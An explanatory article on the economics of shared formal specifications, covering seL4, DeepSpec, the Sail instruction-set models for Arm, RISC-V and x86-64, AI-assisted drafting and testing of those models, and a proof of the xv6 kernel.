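# Reusable formal specifications: when one description can serve many verified programs

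## What a specification costs and how sharing it saves work

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what people want. Unlike a test, which runs the program on a few inputs, a proof covers every input. Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write a formal specification, which states what "correct" means for that program in a language a computer can process.

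Engineers have often written bespoke specifications, which fit one program and are of no use to others. But different programs run on the same few families of processor, use the same programming languages, and follow the same network protocols and cryptographic standards. If people specify these common things once and share the result, they spread the work of writing and checking it over every program that uses it. How much work this saves depends on how much of a specification is common to many programs and how hard it is to fit that part to each one.

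### The parts of a correctness proof

Programmers know many ways to write the code, or implementation, of a function that sorts a list of numbers. The specification is shorter than most of these implementations. In the words of *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the function must return "an ordered permutation of its input". *Ordered* means that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. *Permutation* means that the output holds the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returns an empty list would meet the ordering condition alone, and a function that returns its input unchanged would meet the permutation condition alone.

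The theorem to prove is then that, for every list, the output of this function is ordered and is a permutation of that list. People write such theorems and their proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4 are the main examples.

A specification can leave some choices open. For example, a specification for sorting customer records by surname can allow two customers called Smith to appear in either order, leaving the order to each implementation. An implementation *refines* its specification when the specification allows everything the implementation does. Correctness theorems for large programs usually state that the program refines its specification.

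Even a checked proof depends on things that nobody has proved, which together are called its trusted base. For the sorting function, these include the definitions of "ordered" and "permutation", the statement of the theorem, and a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every program in a language (or every instruction of a processor) does. Without a semantics, a theorem about code has no meaning. The trusted base also includes the proof assistant, which can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points to a soundness bug in Lean.

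Finally, there are axioms, statements that people assume without proof. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) give an example from a repair to the plotting library matplotlib. The repaired code calls an older function that the repair doesn't change. Verifying that function and everything it calls would have been too much work, so they assumed as an axiom that in one of its modes it returns exactly the points that define the plot. Their method tests each such axiom by running the real function on random and hand-picked inputs, which can refute the axiom but cannot prove it.

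### Why the effort moves to the statement

For most of the field's history, the proof took the most work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core with full control over the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification of what the kernel does. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof, including its libraries and frameworks, had 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. The true ratio is a little higher, because the proof left out the boot code and covered only 7,500 lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel.

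The proof took about 20 person-years. The abstract specification, at 4,900 lines, took about four person-months, or one sixtieth of that. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large verifications which suggests that proof size rises with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Saving a few weeks on the specification therefore reduced a team's total work very little.

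The figure of one sixtieth understates the work that went into the specification, however. While Klein and colleagues proved the first of their two refinement steps, they made some 300 changes to the abstract specification, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Some of the 20 person-years therefore went into finding out what the specification should have been. People who do not write the proof themselves have to learn this some other way.

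AI models increasingly write the proofs. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work by Anthropic and the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The properties are far weaker than seL4's. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes proofs that 239 entry points do not crash, under explicit assumptions about execution and limits on the input.

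Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote these proofs. As Donaldson explains, a proof assistant rejects an incorrect proof whoever wrote it, so anything the AI makes up wastes time but does no other harm. The proof assistant cannot catch a mistake in the specification, though, because it only checks the proof against the theorem as stated. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If an AI formalizes the problem and lets the numbers be zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the AI can deliver a certified proof that the theorem is false. The same thing happens in software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI-written cryptographic routine whose proofs all passed even though the specification was based on a misreading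 of the standard.

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI can also write the specification, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues, each with a written description of the problem. The model resolved 85% of them without a formal specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The usual fault was that a specification constrained only part of the required behaviour, like a sorting specification without its permutation condition. The correct specifications were written for each issue by a pipeline that could see the right answer, so the experiment shows that a good specification helps, but not that one can be shared. It does suggest that the bottleneck is now writing the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, likewise report in *The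 proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

### Three layers of a correctness theorem

Whether people can share that work depends on which part of the theorem they are looking at. A correctness theorem has three layers.

The bottom part of a specification is a model of the platform, meaning the machine or language that the program runs on. For a sorting function in C, this model defines what happens when the code writes to an array or adds two integers. None of these definitions are specific to sorting, and a web server in C needs the same ones. A platform model written for many projects to use is called a standard model. The term also covers formal definitions of protocols and standard algorithms.

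The next layer above the platform is the vocabulary people use to state the goal. Here it includes "list", "ordered" and "permutation". Other programs may need terms for graphs, probabilities or prime numbers. A specification library collects definitions of such terms, which people use to write specifications for particular programs.

The top layer is the goal itself, such as that a function returns an ordered permutation of its input. Whether a goal can be shared depends on the program. Everyone wants roughly the same thing from a sorting function, so one goal can serve a thousand implementations, and a published cryptographic standard can be shared in a similar way. But a payroll program has to follow one employer's overtime rules, which no library contains. Similarly, seL4's 4,900-line specification describes one particular kernel and would be wrong for any other.

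A weak enough goal, such as "it does not crash", suits nearly every program. Applying it requires no knowledge of what a library is for, which makes it a natural goal for verifying 123 libraries at once. But a sorting function that doesn't sort would still pass, as long as it never crashes.

A kernel's specification is the top layer for people who verify the kernel, and part of the platform for people who verify a program that runs on it. So a specification written for one implementation may still have many users, provided it suits the programs that run on that implementation as well as the implementation itself.

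### When sharing pays

The costs fit in a simple model. Let S be the cost of writing a shared specification and V the cost of validating it, which means making sure that it is the specification people wanted. Suppose that N programs use it. Each program adds a cost a for adaptation, that is, for fitting the shared specification to the program or the program to it. Each also adds a cost b for the bespoke part that nobody else can use. The average cost per program is then

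(S + V)/N + a + b.

The alternative is to specify and validate each program from nothing, at a cost s. Setting the two equal gives the number of programs at which sharing breaks even:

N = (S + V)/(s − a − b).

In an invented example, specifying a program from scratch takes s = 60 days, the shared specification takes S + V = 300 days, and adaptation and the bespoke part together take a + b = 10 days per program. Each program saves 50 days, so sharing breaks even at 300/50 = 6 programs. With 30 programs, the average falls to 20 days per program, a third of the time needed to start from scratch. If a + b rises to 60 days, each program saves nothing, the denominator is zero, and sharing never recovers the initial 300 days, however many programs use the specification.

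The work repeated for each program, a + b, can affect the break-even number more than the initial work, S + V. Doubling S + V doubles the break-even number, which a popular language or processor can still reach. Raising a + b from 10 days to 50 multiplies it by five, and if sharing saves no work per program, no number of programs is enough to break even.

The seL4 project gives some evidence of how much work adaptation can take. After completing the kernel's proof, its team built a tool that sets up secure configurations of the kernel. Pierce (2019), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, puts the proof of that tool at about four person-years, including one and a half spent upgrading the kernel's specification and proof. The upgrade was needed because the old specification left open some choices that the new proof needed settled. This adaptation work, a in the model, was more than a third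 of the total, even though the people adapting the specification had written it.

About nine of the seL4 project's 20 person-years went into language frameworks, proof tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. These figures are for proofs, and the last is only an estimate, but sharing a specification relies on the same pattern, in which later projects don't have to repeat a large initial effort.

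Validation has its own term because it is easy to skimp on, and because a mistake it misses carries over to all N programs. One method is to run the specification as a test oracle, which decides whether an observed behaviour is allowed. An oracle for sorting takes an input and an output and checks the two conditions. Another method is differential testing, which means running two versions of the same thing on the same inputs and comparing the results. Donaldson and colleagues used it to compare a formal model of a rule in WebGPU's shading language, a language for programming graphics processors, with the Chromium browser's check of that rule. If the two disagree about a program, one of them has a bug.

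A proof can also test whether a specification is strong enough. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) applies a verified insertion sort to the list 3, 1, 2 and proves, from the specification alone, that the result must be 1, 2, 3. The proof would fail if the specification were too weak to determine the answer. The example is small enough for a person to judge at a glance.

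Languages gain features and standards are revised, so the model also has to include upkeep. Let U be the work of maintaining the shared specification over its lifetime, and c the work of keeping each program up to date with the changes. The average becomes (S + V + U)/N + a + b + c, and the break-even number becomes (S + V + U)/(s − a − b − c), where s now includes the upkeep of a specification written from scratch. The table shows four cases with s fixed at 60 days. All its figures are invented, and all except those in the last column are in days.

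| Case | Shared cost (S + V + U) | Cost per program (a + b + c) | Saving per program | Programs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit, no upkeep | 300 | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Good fit, with upkeep | 400 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Poor fit, no upkeep | 300 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| No saving per program | 300 | 60 | 0 | never |

Upkeep is hard to predict because a small change to the code can require a lot of new proof work. When Klein and colleagues added a system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) that combined existing ones, they adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another new feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year. Donaldson sees growing evidence that AI is good at repairing proofs after such changes, which should reduce this part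 of the work. People would still have to decide whether the revised specification is the right one.

### Four requirements for a reusable specification

The most developed account of what makes a specification fit for other people to use comes from DeepSpec, a project of researchers at Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania, Yale and MIT. In *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017) imagined large verified systems built from smaller verified components that many other projects also use. For this they wanted specifications that are rich, two-sided, formal and live.

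A *rich* specification describes complex behaviour in detail. Pierce gives the example of a toy compiler for arithmetic. Two unit tests check that it handles 2 + 2 and 5 + 3 correctly. The rich specification is instead a single theorem that, for every expression, running the compiled code gives the same value as evaluating the expression directly. The more a shared specification covers in this way, the less each program has to add in b.

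A *formal* specification uses a mathematical notation with a clear meaning. In *Ready, Set, Verify!* (2018), Breitner, Spector-Zabusky and colleagues verified part of a library of data structures used by over 4,000 packages in the programming language Haskell. For one kind of set, English comments beside the code gave the rules that every well-formed value must obey. When the researchers turned these comments into Rocq definitions, they found that the checking function the library's developers used for testing left out some of the necessary conditions. The maintainers then corrected the function.

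A specification is *live* when machine-checked proofs connect it to the code itself, not just to a model of the code. Breitner and colleagues used a tool to translate the Haskell library's source into Rocq automatically, instead of rewriting it by hand, and proved their theorems about the translation. To check the tool, they translated the result back into Haskell and ran the library's original tests on it. A live specification makes upkeep harder to ignore, because a change to the code can break a proof, whereas a document can go out of date without anyone noticing.

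The requirement most relevant to sharing is that a specification be *two-sided*, meaning strong enough both to verify the implementation against and to support proofs about the programs that use it. Swamy and Lahiri found a specification that failed the second requirement in a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents had written and verified. It described a hash table, a structure for storing and finding items quickly, with a fixed number of slots. The insert operation returned "true" if it had stored the item and "false" if it had not, and the specification guaranteed that the table was unchanged when the result was "false". But it did not limit when the operation could return "false", so an insert operation that always refused, even with the table empty, would have met the specification. The implementation had been proved correct against this specification, and the gap appeared only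 when an agent wrote a tiny program that inserted an item and tried to prove that a search would find it. Tests of this kind exposed gaps in the specifications of eight algorithms. The other 44 seemed precise enough, though Swamy and Lahiri warn that such small tests can miss problems.

A one-sided specification raises *a*, because the first outside user has to repair it before building on it. The DeepSpec researchers had met this problem on a larger scale with CompCert, a verified compiler for C. The definition of C used to prove the compiler correct did not at first match the needs of people verifying programs written in C. *The Science of Deep Specification*, by Appel, Pierce and colleagues, dates the effort to exercise the specification from both sides to 2006–2015.

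## Processor instruction sets: the Sail models of Arm, RISC-V and x86-64

Most laptops, phones and servers use processors from one of two families, Arm and x86-64 (made by Intel and AMD), and a third, the open standard RISC-V, is becoming more common. Each family has an *instruction set architecture*, which defines what every instruction does to memory and to the registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. Compiler writers generate code for the architecture and chip designers build hardware that implements it, so a formal model of it is useful to both.

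The architecture documents mix prose with informal code, and Arm's runs to around 15,000 pages (Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues, *ArchSem*, 2026). Each verification project used to avoid most of this material by inventing its own instruction set or formalizing a small part of a real one from scratch (Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues, *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes*, 2021). Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, lets people write one large model of an architecture and use it for many purposes.

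### Writing an instruction in Sail

The x86-64 instruction POPCNT counts the ones in a binary number. For 1011, the answer is 3. Intel's manual describes the calculation with a short loop in informal code, and Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026), in *sail-x86*, show that the Sail version looks much the same. With the names changed and the layout shortened, it is:

```
function count_ones(x : bits(64)) -> int = {
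  var n : int = 0;
  foreach (k from 0 to 63) { if x[k] == 0b1 then n = n + 1 };
  n
}
```

According to the top line, the function takes 64 bits and returns a whole number. The loop adds one to *n* for each bit that is 1, and the final *n* is the result. The full definition of the instruction calls this function, writes the count to the destination register and updates the flags, which are single bits that record facts about a result, such as whether it was zero. A model also needs a decoder, which uses the bytes in memory to identify the instruction as POPCNT and locate its operand.

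Because Sail resembles the manual's notation, an engineer can compare the two line by line. Unlike that notation, Sail has an exact meaning, so several tools can work from the same source. The Sail compiler turns a model into an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. Once someone adds code for memory and devices, the emulator can run an operating system. Engineers can also check the behavior of hardware and other emulators against it.

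Isla, another tool for Sail models, runs machine code on unknown inputs, which is called symbolic execution. If the registers RAX and RBX hold the unknown values x and y, the instruction XOR RAX, RBX leaves the expression x ⊕ y in RAX. When the code reaches a condition that depends on an unknown value, Isla follows both outcomes as separate paths. The loop in POPCNT has one such condition for each bit, so the number of paths doubles 64 times.

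With these expressions, an SMT solver can compare two pieces of machine code. The solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, and here those values are inputs on which the two pieces give different results. If the solver proves that there are none, the two pieces agree on every input. Sail can also send a solver questions about functions written in Sail, without going through machine code.

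Some questions are too general for a solver, such as what a loop does when nothing limits how often it runs. For these, Sail can translate a model into definitions for the proof assistants Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) uses the Isabelle version to prove the correctness of a simpler description of how Arm processors translate memory addresses. Islaris, a later framework built on Sail and Isla, lets people prove what a machine-code program does.

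### Where the models came from

The Arm model started inside the company, where Alastair Reid turned the informal code in Arm's manuals into ASL, a machine-readable language. The executable specifications came from the same sources as the manuals, and Reid validated them against test suites, simulators and processor designs. In 2017, a further check compared the specification of one Arm family with separately stated properties of the architecture. It uncovered twelve defects, two of them relevant to security, according to Ueyama and Shinagawa. Researchers then wrote a translator from ASL to Sail, so nobody had to formalize the 15,000 pages by hand.

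RISC-V has had a Sail model since early in its history. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* covers each instruction's written form, encoding and effect, and comes with a guide to adding extensions. RISC-V International has adopted it as an official model, so the organization that changes the architecture also maintains the model. RISC-V International (2026) announced version 0.10 in February.

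x86-64 had no comparable source. Intel has released a preview of an executable specification, but it omits the features that operating systems need, and Intel expects it will be a few more years before the specification can model an operating system starting up. Academic models covered part of the architecture. By Ueyama and Shinagawa's count, one written in the K framework supports 1,632 (39%) of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual, and x86isa, written for the theorem prover ACL2, supports 1,183 (28%). Their own model, sail-x86, supports 4,043 (96%). They count each row of the manual's instruction tables separately, so one operation on four sizes of number can count as four instructions. The sizes in the table come from Ueyama and Shinagawa and from Pérami's 2026 talk *ArchSem*, which shares its title with the paper.

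| Sail model | Origin | Lines of Sail |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Automatic translation of Arm's ASL (316,000 lines) | 433,000 |
| RISC-V | Written in Sail, adopted by RISC-V International | 22,000 |
| x86-64, from x86isa | Automatic translation of an academic model | 30,000 |
| x86-64, sail-x86 | Drafted by a language model from Intel's manual | 28,000 |

Other projects have reused the language and the models. OCaml's package page for Sail lists a model of Morello, an experimental Arm processor with extra memory protection, on which researchers based security proofs. It also lists Microsoft's specification of CHERIoT, a design for small embedded processors. A proof about the operating-system kernel xv6 uses the shared RISC-V model.

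### Drafting a model in four weeks

Ueyama and Shinagawa, at the University of Tokyo, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. They first had it turn Intel's manual into checklists, one for each group of instructions and others for rules that apply across groups. Without the checklists, Claude Code often lost track of what it had already done. It then worked through one group at a time, writing the Sail code and tests and fixing the errors that the tests caught. The developer reviewed the result and chose the next group.

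The manual gives nearly identical code for many related instructions, and a faithful translation repeated all of it. At one point the model had about 45,000 lines. Merging the repeated parts cut it to 23,000, and later additions raised it to about 28,000.

Most of the work took about four weeks. In the first week, the model covered most of the instruction set and could boot Linux if the emulator loaded the kernel directly into memory. By the third week, it could boot FreeDOS from the machine's initial 16-bit mode. In the fourth, Linux running on the emulator ran a virtual machine. Ueyama and Shinagawa call this a case study, not a controlled measurement of how productive the AI was.

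Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) write in *Escaping the Quicksand* that earlier formal definitions of this kind each took a substantial group many years. The sail-x86 timeline suggests that a first draft now takes far less work. But the project started with Sail and Isla, which other people had spent years building, and it left out one of the hardest parts, the behaviour of several processors that share memory. It is also still unclear who will maintain the model. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that academic funding rarely pays for indefinite maintenance, and that companies have little reason to pay for something that also benefits their competitors.

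### Testing the model against real processors

An AI that misreads the manual can make the same mistake in the model and in the test, and the test will then pass. Ueyama and Shinagawa therefore took the expected results from a real processor instead of the AI. They used differential testing, running each instruction on the emulator and on the processor from the same starting state and comparing the registers, flags, memory effects and errors.

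There are too many pairs of 64-bit numbers to test them all, so the arithmetic and logic tests use thirty boundary values, including 0, 1, −1, alternating bit patterns, and the largest and smallest numbers of each size along with their neighbours. An addition takes two inputs, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 combinations at each of four sizes. Each test runs twice, once with the remaining registers set to all zeros and once with them set to all ones. This exposes instructions that change bits they should leave alone or fail to write bits that already held the right value. The suite runs 139,622 tests on an AMD processor and 142,006 on an Intel one, which supports more instructions.

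Even so, the tests missed cases, including one for the CMPXCHG instruction. CMPXCHG compares a value with the register RAX. If they match, it replaces the value with a new one. If they differ, it copies the old value into RAX. The model made the copy in both cases, which is harmless unless RAX is also the destination, because the copy then overwrites the new value with the old one. No test had used RAX that way. The error was found only when the researchers measured which lines of the model their tests had exercised and asked the AI to cover the rest.

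Other errors appeared only when the emulator ran whole operating systems, because their effects show up in later instructions. The emulator booted Linux, FreeBSD, FreeDOS, MS-DOS, Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, among others. The researchers wrote a new Sail compiler for this work. It cut the time to boot Linux from 681 seconds to 33, so they could repeat the runs after each change.

One of these errors concerned paging. Operating systems divide memory into pages, and two pages that look adjacent to a program can be far apart in physical memory. When a single access crossed from one page into the next, the model looked up the physical address of only the first byte and continued from there, so it read or wrote the wrong bytes. The instruction tests could not reveal this because they used a single contiguous block of memory. The error was discovered when it corrupted Linux's memory. Another error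 involved the bytes C4 and C5, which begin a modern vector instruction in 64-bit code but usually mean something else in 32-bit code. Nearly all the tests ran in 64-bit mode.

### When the manual and the hardware disagree

Most of the differences between the model and the processors were errors in the translation, but one was an error in Intel's manual. The instruction SHL EAX, CL shifts the 32-bit number in EAX left by the number of places in CL. EAX is the lower half of the 64-bit register RAX, and on x86-64 any write to EAX sets the upper half to zero. The manual's code wrote nothing when CL was zero, so the model left the upper half unchanged, but real processors cleared it. Ueyama and Shinagawa changed the model and reported the problem, and Intel corrected the manual in June 2026.

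The BSF instruction, which finds the position of the lowest 1 in a number, was harder to specify. Intel's manual leaves the result undefined when the number is zero. The model followed the manual, and the emulator happened to put zero in the destination. Linux then failed to start because its code relies on the destination keeping its old value. AMD's manual guarantees this, and both test processors do it. Ueyama and Shinagawa adopted AMD's rule, which they note is stronger than Intel's guarantee.

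Their choice makes the model more useful, since Linux can run on it. But a proof about a program that uses BSF could then depend on behaviour that Intel has never guaranteed. Testing cannot resolve this, because it reveals only what a processor does, not which behaviour its maker will preserve. With Arm and RISC-V, people who formalize the architecture can ask its owner. Pérami and colleagues, for example, settled subtle questions about Arm through long discussions with the company.

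### Using old code as the specification of new code

Programmers sometimes write machine instructions by hand when speed matters. Ueyama and Shinagawa extracted 6,192 distinct blocks from 377,716 lines of handwritten x86-64 code in seven widely used programs, including Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Each block is a run of 4 to 60 instructions without jumps. They wanted to shorten the blocks with an AI and use the Sail model to check that each new version did the same as the old one.

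The model in its original form was badly suited to this. Take PSUBUSB, which subtracts up to sixteen pairs of bytes at once and returns zero wherever the answer would be negative. The manual describes it with a condition: if x < y, the result is 0, and otherwise it is x − y. With sixteen pairs and two outcomes each, Isla can face 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths for one instruction. The researchers replaced the condition with arithmetic. Let b be the borrow bit of the subtraction, which is 1 when x < y and 0 otherwise, and let m be a byte made of eight copies of b. Then

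max(x − y, 0) = (x − y) & ~m,

where ~ flips every bit and & keeps only the bits that are 1 on both sides. If x = 5 and y = 9, then b = 1, m is all ones, ~m is all zeros and the result is 0. If x = 9 and y = 5, then ~m is all ones and the result is 4. There is only one path.

The new formula is hard to compare with the manual by eye, so for each of 138 such rewrites, the researchers used a solver to prove that the old and new Sail code are equivalent. They could then check the old, more readable version against Intel's documents and use the new, faster one for analysis. With a limit of 60 seconds per block, Isla finished 92% of the blocks with the new model and 76% with the old one.

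Isla could follow the code on a single path in 5,446 blocks. The researchers gave these blocks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for shorter versions. It proposed 789 and left the other blocks unchanged.

| Result of the check | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the old code | 714 |
| Refuted by a counterexample | 41 |
| Unresolved within the time limit | 29 |
| Did not assemble into machine code | 5 |

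The 714 proved versions remove 1,436 of the 12,186 instructions in their blocks, about 12%. Ueyama and Shinagawa's instruction count does not establish how much faster the code runs.

Of the 41 refuted proposals, 39 deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. Nothing later in the block used the register, but the code after the block did. In a separate run of the same kind, the AI proposed a shorter version of an FFmpeg routine that multiplies two numbers, divides by 255 and rounds down. The replacement was a familiar trick that a programmer could easily have accepted as correct, but it rounds to the nearest whole number. For 128 × 1, the old code gives 0 and the new code gives 1.

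Nobody wrote a specification for any of these blocks, because the old code served as the specification of the new. In the cost model, this brings the bespoke part b close to zero. An automatic analysis did the remaining work of finding which registers and flags the rest of the program still needs after each block. The method suits optimization, which is meant to preserve behaviour. It cannot reveal a bug in the old code, since an equivalent replacement has the same bug. Someone also has to check that the surrounding program can use the new version.

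### What the models leave out

The Sail language does not include floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers. Sail models do these calculations by calling ordinary C or C++ functions outside the formal definition, so the rewriting experiment excluded floating-point code. Proving anything about such code requires another definition of the arithmetic.

A Sail model also describes one processor running alone. When several processors share memory, one processor's stores can appear to another in a surprising order. Suppose that x and y are both 0. One processor stores 1 in x and then 1 in y, with an instruction between them that keeps the two stores in order. Another processor loads y, reaches a conditional jump that depends on the value, and then loads x. Arm's architecture allows the second processor to get 1 for y but 0 for x, because it can load x early,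 before the direction of the jump is determined. A model that treats memory as a single table, which each instruction updates in turn, rules out this result, so code proved correct with that model could still fail on a real machine.

Pérami and colleagues built ArchSem to add the missing part without rewriting the instruction models. In ArchSem, an instruction is a series of requests. A load instruction might read one register and receive 0x100, read another and receive 0x1000, request the contents of memory at the sum, 0x1100, and write the result to a third register. The Sail model determines which requests the instruction makes, while a separate *concurrency model* sets the rules for which stored values each load may return. Researchers can usually change either model without changing the other.

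A small interface connects the two models. For Arm, it takes about 400 lines plus some 1,500 register definitions, compared with roughly 400,000 lines for the instruction model. To make the official models fit the interface, Pérami and colleagues added 115 lines and deleted 86 in the Arm model, and added 133 and deleted 34 in the RISC-V model. These changes are very small, but several of the people who built ArchSem also developed Sail, and they extended the language and its Rocq translator in the process, so outsiders might find the same work harder.

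To test ArchSem, the researchers proved that Arm's virtual memory works as operating systems assume. If the operating system configures virtual memory properly, each user program behaves as if it had simple memory of its own and cannot reach the memory of others. The proof covers the whole Arm instruction model in one configuration and rests on assumptions that the researchers consider minor. Part of it is in Rocq, part in Isabelle and part on paper, so no single proof assistant has checked all of it.

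ArchSem's Rocq version does not yet handle atomic swaps or instructions that access memory more than once, because it requires the requests within an instruction to come in a fixed order. ArchSem is also of little use to sail-x86 users so far. In June 2026, Pérami listed a concurrency model for x86, but the only x86 instruction model on the list was a toy one.

### Why some projects write their own RISC-V semantics

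RISC-V has an official model in Sail, a language built for describing instruction sets, and researchers keep writing other models. Bourgeat and colleagues at MIT wrote theirs in Haskell to show that a general-purpose language can also work. The instructions took about 3,000 lines of Haskell, and the settings in which the team used them took a similar amount. An existing tool translated most of the instruction definitions into Rocq. The team postponed proving that their semantics agrees with the official model because Sail's translator produced Rocq definitions too verbose to work with.

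Their design relies on a Haskell *type class*, a list of operations that each implementation can define in its own way. The list has about two dozen operations, such as "get a register" and "load a word from memory", and the definition of every instruction uses only these. The chosen implementation determines what a load does, and different users want different implementations.

For fast simulation, Bourgeat and colleagues plugged in ordinary arrays that the program overwrites as it runs, and in 2019 their simulator ran Linux at about 100,000 instructions per second. Such arrays are hard to reason about in a proof. By contrast, the Rocq version of the Arm model in ArchSem runs about one instruction per second, which is enough for debugging but too slow to start an operating system.

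A compiler proof has to cover every result a load could return, including input from a device, so the model here represents a load as a set of possible outcomes. Leaving unused features out of the model also simplifies the proof. For example, the MIT compiler never produces floating-point instructions, so the model omits them. The model defines some other unused features, such as access to special control registers, as failures. The proof must then show that compiled programs never fail, which means they never use those features.

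A compiler proof shows that everything the semantics allows is acceptable to the programmer, whereas a processor proof uses the same semantics to show that the hardware does only what the semantics allows. Definitions that worked for the compiler produced unmanageably large formulas in the processor proof. The group solved this by representing an instruction as a tree of requests, much as ArchSem does, and computing the conditions they needed from the tree.

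The MIT group then combined the two proofs. The compiler theorem relates the source program to RISC-V code, and the processor theorem relates RISC-V code to the hardware. The combined theorem states that the hardware's input and output match the source program, and it does not mention RISC-V. If the RISC-V semantics contained a mistake, both proofs would have had to work around it, so the semantics no longer has to be trusted. This is the strongest benefit of a two-sided specification, but it requires both proofs to use the same definitions.

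The design also allows two versions of the semantics to appear in one theorem. Some cheap processors have no hardware for multiplication and instead jump to software that computes the product. Bourgeat and colleagues proved that such a processor, with the right software, gives the same results as one with a hardware multiplier. Both machines are instances of a single semantics inside Rocq. If a translator had generated a separate file of definitions for each machine, they would first have had to prove how the two files were related.

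Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, wrote their semantics directly in Rocq instead of translating it from another language. Nobody has proved that the translators from Sail and Haskell to Rocq are correct, so anyone who uses their output has to trust them. Kan and Ertel also wanted to compare RISC-V code directly with LLVM IR, the intermediate code that many compilers use. They therefore used *interaction trees*, as an existing Rocq semantics of LLVM IR does. These resemble the trees of requests above but can also describe programs that never stop. With their semantics, Kan and Ertel proved that three RISC-V instructions do the same as two LLVM instructions that load an item from an array, and that a hardware circuit performs ten integer operations correctly. Both are small examples compared with verifying a compiler or a whole processor.

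Writing a new semantics avoids the need to trust a translator, but it relies on the writer's reading of the standard, so the result has to be validated again. Kan and Ertel proved 131 lemmas about individual instructions and then ran the 3,228 official RISC-V test cases for the features they support. The tests caught a mistake in their definition of an instruction that reads a control register and can also write to it. The standard forbids the write in one special case, but their definition included it, which caused an error when the register was read-only. They had to correct some of the properties they had set out to prove as well as the definitions.

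Using the official model can also involve rewriting it. In *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts*, Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues (2023) proved limits on what untrusted RISC-V code can do when the processor's memory protection is on. Their verification tool works on a small core version of Sail, so they translated the relevant parts of the official model by hand. They also simplified those parts, for example by modelling two protected-memory settings instead of the 16 or 64 in real processors. The cryptographic library SymCrypt likewise relies on hand-written models of the vector instructions its code uses.

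The separate models may now be easier to connect, because Pérami and colleagues have improved Sail's Rocq translator since the MIT group's complaint. It now produces the kind of request tree that the MIT group arrived at independently. Both groups that wrote their own semantics hoped to see it proved consistent with the official one, but neither had a proof when they published. Until someone provides one, a theorem proved on one RISC-V model does not automatically hold on another, and validation is left to several small groups of users instead of one large one.

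## An operating-system kernel proved on the shared RISC-V model

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Like Unix, it has files, processes and a command shell, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved it correct on the official Sail model of RISC-V instead of writing a RISC-V semantics of their own. Nobody had designed xv6 with a proof in mind. Apart from bug fixes and a few other small changes, they verified the kernel as it was.

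The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. AI agents wrote most of it and tools generated the rest. The work took the two researchers 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL, the framework for reasoning about code on the Sail model.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler or define what C means. But the proof has to deal with whatever code the compiler produced. For example, xv6 divides a distance in memory by 360, the size of a record. To avoid the slow division instruction, the compiler, GCC, shifts the number to divide it by 8, then divides by 45 by multiplying by a constant. The constant is chosen so that 45 times it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. The same trick works with four-bit numbers, where only the remainder after dividing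 by 16 counts. Since 5 × 13 = 65 leaves 1, multiplying by 13 divides multiples of 5 by 5. For instance, 15 × 13 = 195 leaves 3. The agents had to prove that GCC's shift and multiplication give the same result as dividing by 360.

### What the console may show

The final theorem is stated only in terms of what a person at the machine could observe, which is the power going on and off and the console input and output. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the echo program. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the search may print only "again" or an error. These guarantees depend on nearly everything in the kernel, including the disk driver, crash recovery and the switching of programs between cores.

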